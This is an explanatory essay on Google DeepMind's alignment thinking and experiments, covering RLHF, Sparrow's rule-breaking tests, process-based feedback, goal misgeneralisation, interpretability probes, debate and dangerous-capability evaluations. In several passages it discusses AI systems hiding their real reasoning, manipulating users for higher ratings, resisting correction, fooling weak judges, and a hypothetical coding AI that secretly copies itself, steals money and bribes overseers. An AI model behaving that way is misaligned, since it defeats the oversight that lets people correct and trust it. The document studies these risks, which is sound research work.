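Other listeners defended him. They pointed out that deliberating about whether an action breaks a rule gives a system no particular reason to seize power. They also argued that the rest of a clever system can get around a shallow safety check more easily than one that draws on everything the system understands. These are good reasons to prefer deliberation in a system that is trying to follow the rules, but getting such a system is a separate problem.

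### Understanding ethics and following it

Patel made this objection during the interview, saying that people who worry about alignment accept that a powerful system will understand the effects of its actions, but worry that it will care about different effects than people do. In the charity example, a system that cared only about the amount raised could list the same options, make the same predictions and send the exaggerated letter.

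Legg replied that the system would need a really good understanding of ethics, and that developers would have to communicate to it which values to follow. Patel asked how anybody could be confident that a superhuman system would keep those values. Legg answered that a system that consistently based its decisions on them would do nothing to undermine them. This is a reasonable argument about a system that already has the right values, but a system with the wrong ones would have the same reason to resist correction, so the initial training matters even more.

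When Patel asked how the system would learn the values, Legg said, "Yeah, that's the challenge." He then returned to capabilities, saying that a system could not be consistently ethical without a good model of the world, good reasoning and a good understanding of ethics. Patel wanted to know what else would be needed, since a model that has read Mao's books will understand Maoist ethics along with many other kinds. He asked what would make it follow the kind its developers had chosen. Legg said that the developers would specify the principles and check the system as it worked, until they were assured that it followed them at least as well as a group of human experts would.

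Patel then asked whether rewarding a system whenever it seemed to follow the principles might train it to deceive. Legg agreed that reinforcement had "some dangerous aspects". He thought that checking the system's reasoning and its understanding of ethics was more robust.

He did not explain what developers should do when a check fails. The usual remedy is more training, but that raises Rohin Shah's concern that a system trained against a measure of alignment may learn to hide its real reasons. If developers use the check only to decide whether to release the system, they still need another way to build a good system.

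Checking also works only if the written reasoning is what leads to the decision. A model could choose the exaggerated letter for one reason and write down another. The checkers must also be able to follow the argument. This may be easier than judging an answer alone, since they can look for the faulty step. But Legg was talking about systems that might surpass any expert, and human experts can apply his standard only to decisions they understand.

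People discussing the interview online disagreed about how much of this Legg had missed. Some thought he had only proposed a way to make models more capable. Others found his proposal more concrete than anything they had heard from OpenAI or Anthropic. One supporter guessed that he meant a larger program that would ask a language model for a plan and then separately check whether the plan met the stated principles.

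Legg never described the system in that much detail. If he meant something like this, the proposal partly answers Patel, because a planner with bad goals would still have to get its plans past a reviewer. Developers would then need a reviewer that applied the principles faithfully and that the planner couldn't fool. Building one would be easier than aligning the planner if the reviewer could be a weaker or more specialised system, and about as hard if it couldn't.

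### How far Legg spoke for the company

Later in the conversation, Patel asked which line of safety research Legg was most optimistic about. Legg was reluctant to choose, but said he saw promise in work with a System 2 flavour, such as Geoffrey Irving's Deliberative Dialogue project, a version of debate in which AI tools help people judge the arguments. He described it as a way to scale alignment to increasingly powerful systems. Debate addresses one of the gaps in Legg's own proposal, because the opposing debater has a reason to point out the bad step that a human reader would miss.

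Legg also said that concrete safety thresholds were a sensible idea but hard to write down. He called all this "my take" and said that people at Google DeepMind held many different views, so the interview is weak evidence of a company plan. But his opinions mattered inside the company. Hassabis told Dwarkesh Patel in *Demis Hassabis*, a February 2024 episode of the same podcast, that Legg was among the people who chaired its internal safety councils.

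Legg later endorsed the broader approach of the April 2025 paper, which includes containment as a second line of defence. This is compatible with what he told Patel, since a developer can think containment is unlikely to succeed alone and still want it as a backup. But he gave little hint of that view in the interview.

### Hassabis on caution, planning and human raters

Hassabis had more authority than Legg to speak for Google DeepMind. He ran it until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

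In a January 2023 TIME profile, Hassabis called for caution, saying, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". He compared many people in AI to experimenters who don't realise that they are holding dangerous material. DeepMind was delaying the release of its chatbot, Sparrow, to make it more reliable with features based on reinforcement learning, such as citing sources. Hassabis made no claim about whether reinforcement learning would work on AGI.

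In an interview for the Swiss newspaper *NZZ*, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, Ruth Fulterer (2023) noted that OpenAI had relied on large amounts of data and on reward systems that steered the model during training. She asked whether DeepMind's competing product would have the same components. Hassabis answered the part about data, saying he had been a little disappointed that the brute force of more data and computing power gave the best results, but that DeepMind was building on it too. On the reliability of chatbots, he said that nobody can fully test a learning system, so it would be very difficult to get the error rate to zero. Legg's worry about scattered corrections stems from the same limit, though Hassabis was talking about wrong answers, for example to medical questions.

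In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* quoted Hassabis on the techniques behind generative AI: "it's not the whole solution either". The gaps he listed were planning, reasoning and memory, which are abilities a more general system would need, so the remark was about capabilities rather than alignment methods.

Hassabis had a plan for filling some of those gaps. In June he told *WIRED* about Gemini, the model Google DeepMind was then building, in the same interview as the ambiguous remark about things that should "work". *Google DeepMind's CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT* reported that Gemini would use techniques that had helped AlphaGo win. BGR's *Here's Why Google Thinks Its Gemini AI Will Surpass ChatGPT* identifies two AlphaGo techniques, reinforcement learning and a tree search that looked ahead through possible moves.

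Reinforcement learning in AlphaGo differed from RLHF because a computer can work out from the rules who has won a game of Go, so the reward is always correct. RLHF learns its reward from human judgments, so that reward can be wrong in all the ways that people can. Hassabis's enthusiasm for reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that he trusted human feedback to keep a powerful system safe.

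Hassabis spoke at greater length about human feedback in July, on *The Verge*'s podcast *Decoder*. In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, the host, Nilay Patel (2023), asked whether AI would always need large numbers of low-paid workers to label data and rate outputs. Hassabis said that human raters were the best safety check available for now. He thought different versions of a model might rate each other in future. They might not be as good as people, but they could do the routine rating, and people could check a sample at the end.

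He cited AlphaZero as a precedent. It began with random moves and became superhuman at Go and chess by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its developers still tested it against outside opponents, because their internal measures of progress might have been misleading. But the rules of the game determined who won when AlphaZero or AlphaGo played, whereas there may be no comparable way to check whether one language model's rating of another is right.

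People checking a sample of an AI rater's judgments would catch only the errors they can see. Suppose the rater misjudges 10 per cent of answers. If the checkers spot nine in ten of its mistakes, they will estimate its error rate at 9 per cent. On harder work, where they might spot only one mistake in ten, they will estimate 1 per cent, even though the actual rate is still 10 per cent. The scheme Hassabis described could make feedback much cheaper, but the checks would be less informative on the work that people most need help with.

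In the same interview, Hassabis suggested something close to Legg's System 2, three months before Legg did. He told Patel that Go and chess programs search ahead before playing, and sometimes switch from their first choice to a better move. He suggested that a language model might plan and criticise its own output in a similar way. He was discussing how to make answers more factual, and he didn't extend the idea to a model's values.

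### Whether Hassabis thought RLHF would suffice

In 2023, Hassabis came closest to saying whether alignment methods would scale in a September interview for TIME's list of influential people in AI. The interviewer asked whether reinforcement learning and scale could entirely solve hallucination, the tendency of language models to present guesses as facts. Hassabis thought reinforcement learning might make models ten times better at avoiding hallucination, but that a full solution would need "some other innovations". For instance, models might look facts up or check a draft answer with Google Search.

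DeepMind had already seen an improvement of about that size. Hassabis said that work on Sparrow had cut its error rate in following rules and sticking to certain kinds of behaviour from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The difficulty was doing this without making the model duller and less able to answer. A 1 per cent error rate is respectable for a chatbot but would be alarming in a system that could cause a disaster with one mistake.

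Hassabis said in 2023 that reinforcement learning would not completely fix language models' known problems with accuracy. The remedies he suggested help a model find the right facts, but they would do little about a model that had the right facts and misled people anyway. In his TIME, Axios and *Decoder* interviews that year, he did not say whether RLHF would be enough to align AGI.

Hassabis told TIME that the most pressing task for researchers was to develop rigorous tests of what models can do, such as whether they can deceive people or copy themselves across data centres. He imagined perhaps hundreds of tests, with a mark of approval that governments and consumers could rely on. Developers would fix any system that failed before releasing it, perhaps working inside a secure simulation. He wasn't worried about existing systems, but thought researchers had perhaps only a couple of years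 to prepare for the ones that would need such tests.

In February 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Hassabis what it would take to align something smarter than a human. Patel described a system that changes a million lines of software at once, in ways that people can't fully understand, so that they can't label the result as good or bad. Hassabis listed several ideas, which did not include RLHF: stricter evaluations, narrow AI tools to help people analyse what the more general system was doing, secure sandboxes for experiments, and research into the concepts a model has formed.

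Elsewhere in the interview with Patel, Hassabis credited RLHF with helping to connect language models to reality, because the raters live in the real world. He said that DeepMind had helped pioneer the method and that it could be useful for safety as well as performance. When Patel asked what the company would do if a model turned out to be able to help an ordinary person build a biological weapon, Hassabis listed "more RLHF" among the possible fixes, along with different guardrails and removing some of the training data.

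In that last answer, Hassabis described RLHF as a way to repair a fault that testers have already found. This is consistent with Legg's criticism, which was about the faults nobody has found. It also explains why Hassabis emphasized tests so much, since a developer can only patch what the tests reveal. But he was answering a question about one dangerous ability, so the remark is not enough to establish his whole view of RLHF.

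Hassabis also hoped that capable systems would explain themselves. He told Patel that he could not find Garry Kasparov's chess moves himself, but could understand them if Kasparov explained them afterwards. A system might explain its own decisions in the same way, and in mathematics it might even supply a proof. This would work only if developers were confident that the system was revealing what it actually thought, which is why Hassabis singled out deception as a root trait to rule out.

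The chess comparison is encouraging for explanations that people can check themselves. A strong player can test Kasparov's explanation by playing out the moves, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line, so neither has to trust whoever supplied it. An explanation of why a million-line change to a program is safe would be much harder to check independently, so people would have to rely more on the system's honesty.

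### Reading a model's reasoning since 2023

Legg and Hassabis both wanted people to be able to follow how a system reached its decisions, and part of what they described soon became common. From late 2024, AI companies released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This process resembles Legg's System 2, and developers can read the text. But the models learn much of this skill through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and Legg had recommended checking a system's reasoning partly because he was wary of reinforcement.

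*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several laboratories, including Legg and Shah, describes a model's written reasoning as a useful but fragile opportunity for safety. On a hard enough task, a model needs this text as working memory, so a plan to do something harmful is likely to appear in it. Developers could lose this advantage by accident. Enough training on results alone might make the text drift away from ordinary language, and rewarding text that looks harmless may teach a model to leave out its real reasons. Future models might also do most of their reasoning without writing it down.

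In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. People may still catch many problems by reading a less transparent model's reasoning, but the decline poses a difficulty for Legg's proposal, under which people would rely more on that reasoning as systems became more capable.

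## DeepMind's experiments on human feedback and its failures

By the time Legg and Hassabis gave these interviews, DeepMind researchers had tested several kinds of feedback on language models and had begun looking for ways to check a model's reasoning by examining its internal workings. Most of the experiments used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind described in 2022. The researchers used tasks that people could check, such as school mathematics and film reviews, which allowed them to count failures. The results therefore bear only indirectly on systems whose work people can't check.

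### Training a chatbot to follow rules

Sparrow, the chatbot whose release DeepMind was delaying in early 2023, was a thorough trial of RLHF. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, including Hassabis and Geoffrey Irving, built it from Chinchilla and described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They wrote 23 short rules instead of only asking raters whether an answer was good or harmful. The rules included bans on making threats, claiming to have feelings and offering financial advice.

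In one task, raters chose the best of several possible replies. In another, they tried to talk Sparrow into breaking a single assigned rule, then judged whether it had. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement and used reinforcement learning to improve Sparrow's scores on both. Sparrow could also search Google and show raters the passage it had relied on. In the strongest version, it drafted eight replies at each turn, half of them using search results, and the reward models picked one.

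Participants got this version to break the rule in 8 per cent of the conversations in which they tried. Google DeepMind's announcement (2022) gave a rate roughly three times as high for the original model, which had a prompt but no such training. The 8 per cent figure is well above the 1 per cent error rate that Hassabis gave TIME a year later, so he may have been referring to a later version or an easier test.

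Ordinary users, who are not trying to cause violations, would presumably see fewer of them. A determined attacker would see more, because they could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would give an attacker about an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The average also combines very different results for different rules. Training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggested several causes. Sparrow often found persuasive web pages to support a medical answer or a stereotype. The team had collected less data on some rules to spare its raters distress. Many of the people choosing the best replies had never done the rule-breaking task, so they may have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke a rule.

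Splitting one broad judgement into narrow ones made the feedback more reliable. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters was 0.53 when they judged conversations against specific rules and 0.37 when they judged the same conversations for harm in general. A classifier trained on the separate rules was also better at telling bad conversations from acceptable ones than one trained on a single safety label, and it needed less data.

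However, a list of rules covers only what its writers thought of. When participants tried to get the untrained model to do anything harmful, at least 19 of 566 conversations exposed harms that none of the specific rules mentioned.

Some harms don't show up in any single conversation. For example, a chatbot might never insult women but rarely mention one when asked about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the behaviour raters could see in a conversation but made this kind of bias somewhat worse. They gave Sparrow ambiguous questions about social groups, to which the right answer was "I don't know", and scored its bias from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always in line with it). The average rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after training, apparently because the model had become less likely to say that it didn't know.

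The researchers had trouble with this kind of judgement too. In one conversation a user asked Sparrow to help find a boyfriend, then said they wanted someone kind and caring like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it was "clearly not a male". When the team discussed whether this was acceptable, one member said Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't and judged the reply pretty good. A third person then noticed that the reply implied the chatbot had a gender.

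Glaese and colleagues used the exchange to argue that people will need back-and-forth discussion to supervise models accurately, and that capable models could supply some of the corrections, including by debating each other. They admitted that the early evidence was mixed. Model-written critiques had helped people notice flaws in summaries, but in a different experiment explanations had not made people's answers more accurate. They said their own methods were limited to harms that raters can detect without much help. Sparrow is good evidence that RLHF can reduce faults people recognise, but it leaves open whether RLHF can reduce the faults they miss.

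### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Process-based feedback, one component of the alignment team's plan, is meant to get around this by having people judge each step of a model's reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared it with outcome-based feedback, which depends only on the final answer. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and a public collection of school mathematics problems, holding back 1,319 for testing.

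DeepMind's researchers measured two kinds of error separately. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems the model gets wrong. The trace error rate is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose written reasoning contains at least one mistake. Trace errors are harder to catch because somebody has to read the reasoning, while a program can check a final answer against the answer key.

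One of the models solved a math problem correctly through faulty reasoning. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It calculated that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave the correct answer of 12. Outcome-based feedback would reward this solution in full.

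Each model made 96 attempts at every problem. The system then chose among them by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model's scores.

| Training | How the system chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
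| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the scores of an outcome reward model | Reward model trained on outcomes | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the scores of an outcome reward model | Reward model trained on outcomes | 12.7% | 3.4% |
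| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the scores of a process reward model | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows differed little in final-answer accuracy, although the one trained by imitation saw a full worked solution to every problem and the other saw little more than the answers. Their reasoning differed much more, but those figures are noisy because raters disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The second kind of model's 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 per cent if both raters had to flag an error and 31.7 per cent if one was enough, and this range overlaps with the imitation model's. However, the same pattern also appears when a reward model chooses the answer.

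A reward model trained only on whether each solution reached the right answer was surprisingly good at judging reasoning. Its scores for individual steps agreed with human judgements of those steps 85 per cent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a bad step was simpler for the reward model than solving the problem. This explains why reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores produced much sounder reasoning than reinforcement learning directly on the answers.

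DeepMind's researchers warned against generalising from their results in mathematics because it is an unusually favourable case. A wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards right steps. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

The argument for using process-based feedback on advanced systems comes from cases like that one. Suppose a company trains an assistant on how satisfied users are at the end of the month. The assistant could earn a better score by steering users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, a later change in users' tastes doesn't raise the action's rating, so training doesn't favour causing that change. The same reasoning would apply to a more powerful system that might take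 control of the whole rating process. Uesato and colleagues presented this as an untested motivation, and school mathematics gave them no way to test it.

Process-based feedback requires people to understand the steps they are judging. A computer can optimise a chip's layout for power use and area without anyone understanding why the layout works, but rating each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Human experts judging AlphaGo move by move might well have marked down Move 37. Uesato and colleagues thought process-based methods would need to improve human understanding to compete with outcome-based ones, perhaps with AI help such as debate.

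Step-by-step training also did little to help the models with unfamiliar problems. All of them got between 60 and 70 per cent of a set of pre-algebra problems wrong, with no clear pattern by type of feedback. Using a reward model to decide which problems to decline was more useful. When the system declined the 30 per cent of school problems on which the reward model was least confident, the error rate fell from 14.1 per cent to 2.7 per cent on the problems it answered.

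Developers have since relied heavily on rewarding outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which replaces people's preferences with rewards that can come from an external check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. The 2022 experiments give some reason to expect this method to produce correct answers, but also a reason not to assume that the reasoning a model writes down is sound, which matters to anyone hoping to supervise a system by reading that reasoning.

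### Feedback from another model

Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF with RLHF, as described earlier, to test whether a model could replace the human raters. The 2024 conference version lists most of the authors under Google DeepMind. The team trained the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and used the largest version to compare answers. The larger model wrote out reasoning before each choice. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, because an answer's position in the prompt can affect a model's choice.

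People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71 per cent of the time when the labels came from AI, and 73 per cent when they came from people. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. The difference between AI and human labels was not statistically significant in either case.

In this main comparison, the judge was much larger than the model it was judging. In scalable oversight, a person or a weaker model has to supervise a stronger one. Lee and colleagues came closer to that situation in two further tests. In one, the labeller was the same size as the model being trained, and people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68 per cent of the time. In the other, a model scored its own answers to requests for help, with no separate reward model, and people preferred the version trained on those scores 66 per cent of the time.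 A judge therefore doesn't have to be more capable than the model it trains, at least on tasks like these, where recognising a better answer may be easier than writing one.

But the experiment relied on human judgement. The researchers compared prompts for the AI labeller by how often its choices matched people's, and people rated the final results. Neither check would be possible on work that nobody can judge. If an AI labeller and a human rater share a blind spot, they will agree and both be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can also distort what the model learns.

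Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work. Still, the result gives little reason to think the AI labels contained much that people had missed, which a method for supervising superhuman work would have to provide.

### Correct feedback and the wrong goal

Better raters would not prevent goal misgeneralisation, since it can happen even when all the feedback is correct. In a clear example from Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it doesn't know at the start. It gains a reward for visiting the correct next sphere, loses points for visiting a wrong one, and can see the rewards it has received so far.

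During training, the agent sometimes had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the route, and carry on alone, which saved it from finding the order by trial and error. Whenever a partner was present, the goal of visiting the spheres in the right order and the goal of following the partner led to the same behaviour.

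Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", which visited the spheres in a bad order. A sensible agent would follow it to the first couple of spheres, notice the penalty, and start exploring instead. The trained agent kept following and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It had enough information to detect the problem, but no partner had misled it in training, so it had never needed to use the information that way.

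The researchers compared this with an ordinary breakdown by turning the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and scored about as well as if it had done nothing. The agent following the anti-expert still navigated around obstacles very well, and that skill made it lose more points. Likewise, the more capable a system is, the more harm it can do with the wrong goal.

The agent's training included an extra exercise in predicting where its partner was. This may have encouraged it to pay attention to the partner, though the agent earned no reward for following. The researchers proposed training it with a wider variety of partners so that it would learn which ones to trust.

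Language models showed a milder version of the problem. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" It behaved as though its goal was to ask at least one question before answering. They were less sure about their InstructGPT example. OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the raters may have preferred the harmful answers. In that case the feedback was wrong, and the example would not be an instance of the problem.

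These cases show that a system can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback, but they give little evidence of how often that happens. Shah and colleagues acknowledged designing many of the examples to produce the failure, though they came across the sphere-visiting agent's failure in an existing system. They asked for studies of how often such failures occur and whether they become more or less common as models grow.

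The researchers had to use an imaginary case to show how the failure could become catastrophic. A company trains an AI programmer by having people compare its proposed changes to software, and the system learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, which people use to accept a change. For a while, the best way to get clicks is to write good software. Once the system understands who is monitoring it and what they would do, it secretly copies itself, steals money and bribes people to click. The researchers called the story quite implausible as written, but knew of no technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe.

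The agent with the spheres did not try to hide what it was doing, and nothing suggests that it knew its designers would object. The claim that a model could go from copying an untrustworthy partner to deceiving an overseer therefore rests on argument. Shah and colleagues drew some hope from the difference, because a model that deceives people must in some sense know that they don't want what it is doing. If researchers could find that knowledge inside the model, they could train against it, although the model might then learn to deceive their tools as well.

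### Looking inside Chinchilla

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind tested two ways of finding out what happens inside a large language model. One was circuit analysis, which tries to trace the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Chinchilla. Earlier work had studied much smaller models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, about 1/600 the size of Chinchilla.

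DeepMind researchers studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The model has to work out which answer is right and also give the letter beside it. The second part is harder than it sounds. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla named the right letter only 26 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among four options, while the full model did so 68 per cent of the time.

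Chinchilla has 80 layers. Each layer has 64 attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another, and one larger component that processes the information at each position, for a total of 5,200 components across the model. The model's final scores for A, B, C and D are, after some rescaling, the sum of the components' contributions, so the researchers could measure the direct contribution of each one. They found that 45 components supplied 80 per cent of the total contribution towards the correct letter.

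They checked this using activation patching. They ran the model on two questions with different correct letters, copied the activity of the 45 components from one run into the other, and found that the answer mostly changed to match. Existing techniques for finding the important parts of a model therefore worked on a large one, which had not been certain beforehand.

Working out what those parts were doing was harder. Some of the attention heads appeared to find the correct letter by its position, representing something like "the second item in the list". The researchers tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters, which should have made no difference if the heads used only position. Their simplified account of the heads then recovered only a third to a half of the effect, so the heads used position to some extent, but also something specific to the usual letters.

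Lieberum and colleagues described their results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory" and the work as very labour-intensive. They studied only six subjects on which Chinchilla did well, and mainly explained how the model turned a chosen answer into a letter, with little on how it arrived at the answer. Even for a behaviour as simple as picking a letter, their explanation was weakest on what components do in untested situations, which an overseer looking for deception would need to know.

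The other approach was to look directly for what a model knows, without working out the mechanism in detail. This would help with a problem Shah had raised, which was how to tell whether a model is being dishonest or is ignorant. Glaese and colleagues had also said that Sparrow's training did not address honesty directly, and that progress on honesty would require tools like these.

Contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2023, aimed to find a model's knowledge without telling the search which answers are true. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It then trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and gives the probability that each version is true. The training minimises

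[ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version. The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part stops the probe from calling everything 50–50. The hope was that few things inside a model other than its knowledge would be this consistent.

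Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions would minimize the formula just as well. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both parts of the formula would then be exactly zero, the best possible result, even though the probe has found nothing about cats or mammals.

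The proof shows that such useless probes exist, but not that training will produce them. To test whether it does, the researchers asked Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The method had judged the reviews well on the unaltered prompts, but its accuracy fell to 50 per cent on the altered ones, the same as guessing, and many of the probes detected the added word instead of the sentiment. Two other methods that work without labelled answers failed in the same way.

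A more realistic version of the experiment added the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, and the probes' predictions matched her opinion of the film. In a further test, Alice gave no opinion on the question, but the prompt described her as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent search probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The two other methods mostly produced the right answer this time.

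Farquhar and colleagues left open whether the probes in the film test had tracked Alice's beliefs or only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice in the prompt. Either way, the probes were not detecting the model's own view.

The researchers expected future methods to avoid silly distractions like "Banana" but to have trouble telling a model's knowledge from the beliefs of characters it can represent. A capable model can represent what many people believe, and each person's beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's knowledge. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the views of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

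A probe trained on labelled answers worked well in all the researchers' experiments. But somebody has to supply the labels, and people may not know the right answers when the system is superhuman. This method of looking inside the model therefore has the same problem that makes human feedback unreliable.

### Later tests of oversight

Google DeepMind tested debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a capable language model argued for different answers, and a weaker model judged between them. The paper compared this with "consultancy", in which a single capable model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, and with the judge answering alone. Earlier work had covered a single reading task on which the judge had less information than the debaters. The new experiments added mathematics, coding, logic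 and questions about images.

When the researchers assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. This supports the idea that a judge can better resist a persuasive argument when someone else has a reason to attack it. But consultancy is easy to beat under those rules, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time and a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy does not establish that judges do better with debaters than without them.

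Kenton and colleagues used a weak language model as the judge in place of a person, but people may be fooled by different arguments than a model would be. Using models let them test a gap in ability between judge and debater, which is the right kind of test for superhuman AI. However, the judge was only somewhat less capable than the debater, and the researchers knew the correct answers.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulties of scalable oversight, notes that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could in principle improve the stronger one. But training, unlike a one-off test, gives the stronger model many opportunities to discover which arguments the judge wrongly accepts. By 2025, proposals for scalable oversight included debate, self-critique, and games in which one model has to convince a less capable model that its answer is right.

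The alignment team kept investing in this line of work, which it later called amplified oversight. An October 2024 post by Shah, Farquhar and Anca Dragan lists it among the team's big bets, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. The experiments give that choice some support. They showed that models can supply useful feedback even when they are no more capable than the model being trained, and that a weak judge does better when an adviser faces an opponent than when the adviser is alone.

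The case for interpretability was weaker. Researchers could locate the important parts of a large model but could not yet explain them reliably. The most direct attempt to find a model's knowledge without labels had failed. These limits were a problem for the March 2023 plan, which relied heavily on interpretability tools.

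## The May 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks

Developers who cannot read a model's goals from its internal workings have to judge it largely by what it does. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which appeared on 24 May, describes how they might do this before a model causes a disaster. It proposes tests for the most dangerous things a model might be able or inclined to do, and a procedure for acting on the results, but contains no experiments.

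Toby Shevlane, the lead author, worked at Google DeepMind, as did nine of the other twenty authors, including Allan Dafoe. The rest came from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities, policy institutes and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was already testing companies' models before release. They included Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The day after the paper appeared, DeepMind published a summary on its website, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), which repeated the main claims and presented the framework as DeepMind's work with outside colleagues. The summary is stronger evidence of DeepMind's position than the paper alone, because so many institutions had to agree on the paper's text. It makes the proposal closer to a company position than the alignment team's plan, which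 DeepMind had not endorsed.

### What the authors thought of existing training methods

Shevlane and colleagues began their argument for testing by briefly remarking that models acquire their abilities and behaviour during training, and that current methods for steering this process are "imperfect". They cited DeepMind's own paper on goal misgeneralisation, which the website summary also mentions, and an OpenAI study of the reward models used in RLHF.

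Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that as they selected or trained harder for answers that a reward model scored highly, the true quality of the answers first rose and then fell. The reward model's own scores kept rising even as the answers got worse.

Measuring true quality with human raters would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled comparisons, and the researchers used these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In the simplest version of the experiment, a language model wrote n answers and a small reward model picked the best. The true score then followed the formula

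R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, α measures how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β measures how quickly the improvement wears off. The score peaks when d reaches α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

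The labels in this experiment contained no careless mistakes, because they always matched the large reward model's scores. The decline therefore came from the small models copying the standard imperfectly, a separate problem from the raters' blind spots. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. A penalty on drifting from the original model, like the one in OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues suspected this result depended on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

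An engineer can avoid the decline by stopping near the peak, but needs a trustworthy measure of quality to know where the peak is. Gao and colleagues built one for their experiments, but nobody has one for work that people can't judge.

"Imperfect" is a mild word for these problems, and Shevlane and colleagues did not predict whether the methods would fail on AGI. Their argument depended only on the weaker claim that a developer can't assume training has worked and so has to check.

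### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to run two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could cause severe harm if somebody misused it, or if the model itself were inclined to. An alignment evaluation measures whether it has that inclination. For example, testers could check a model's capability by putting it on an isolated computer and telling it to break into another one. They could check its alignment by giving it an ordinary programming job that would go faster if it broke in, and seeing whether it did.

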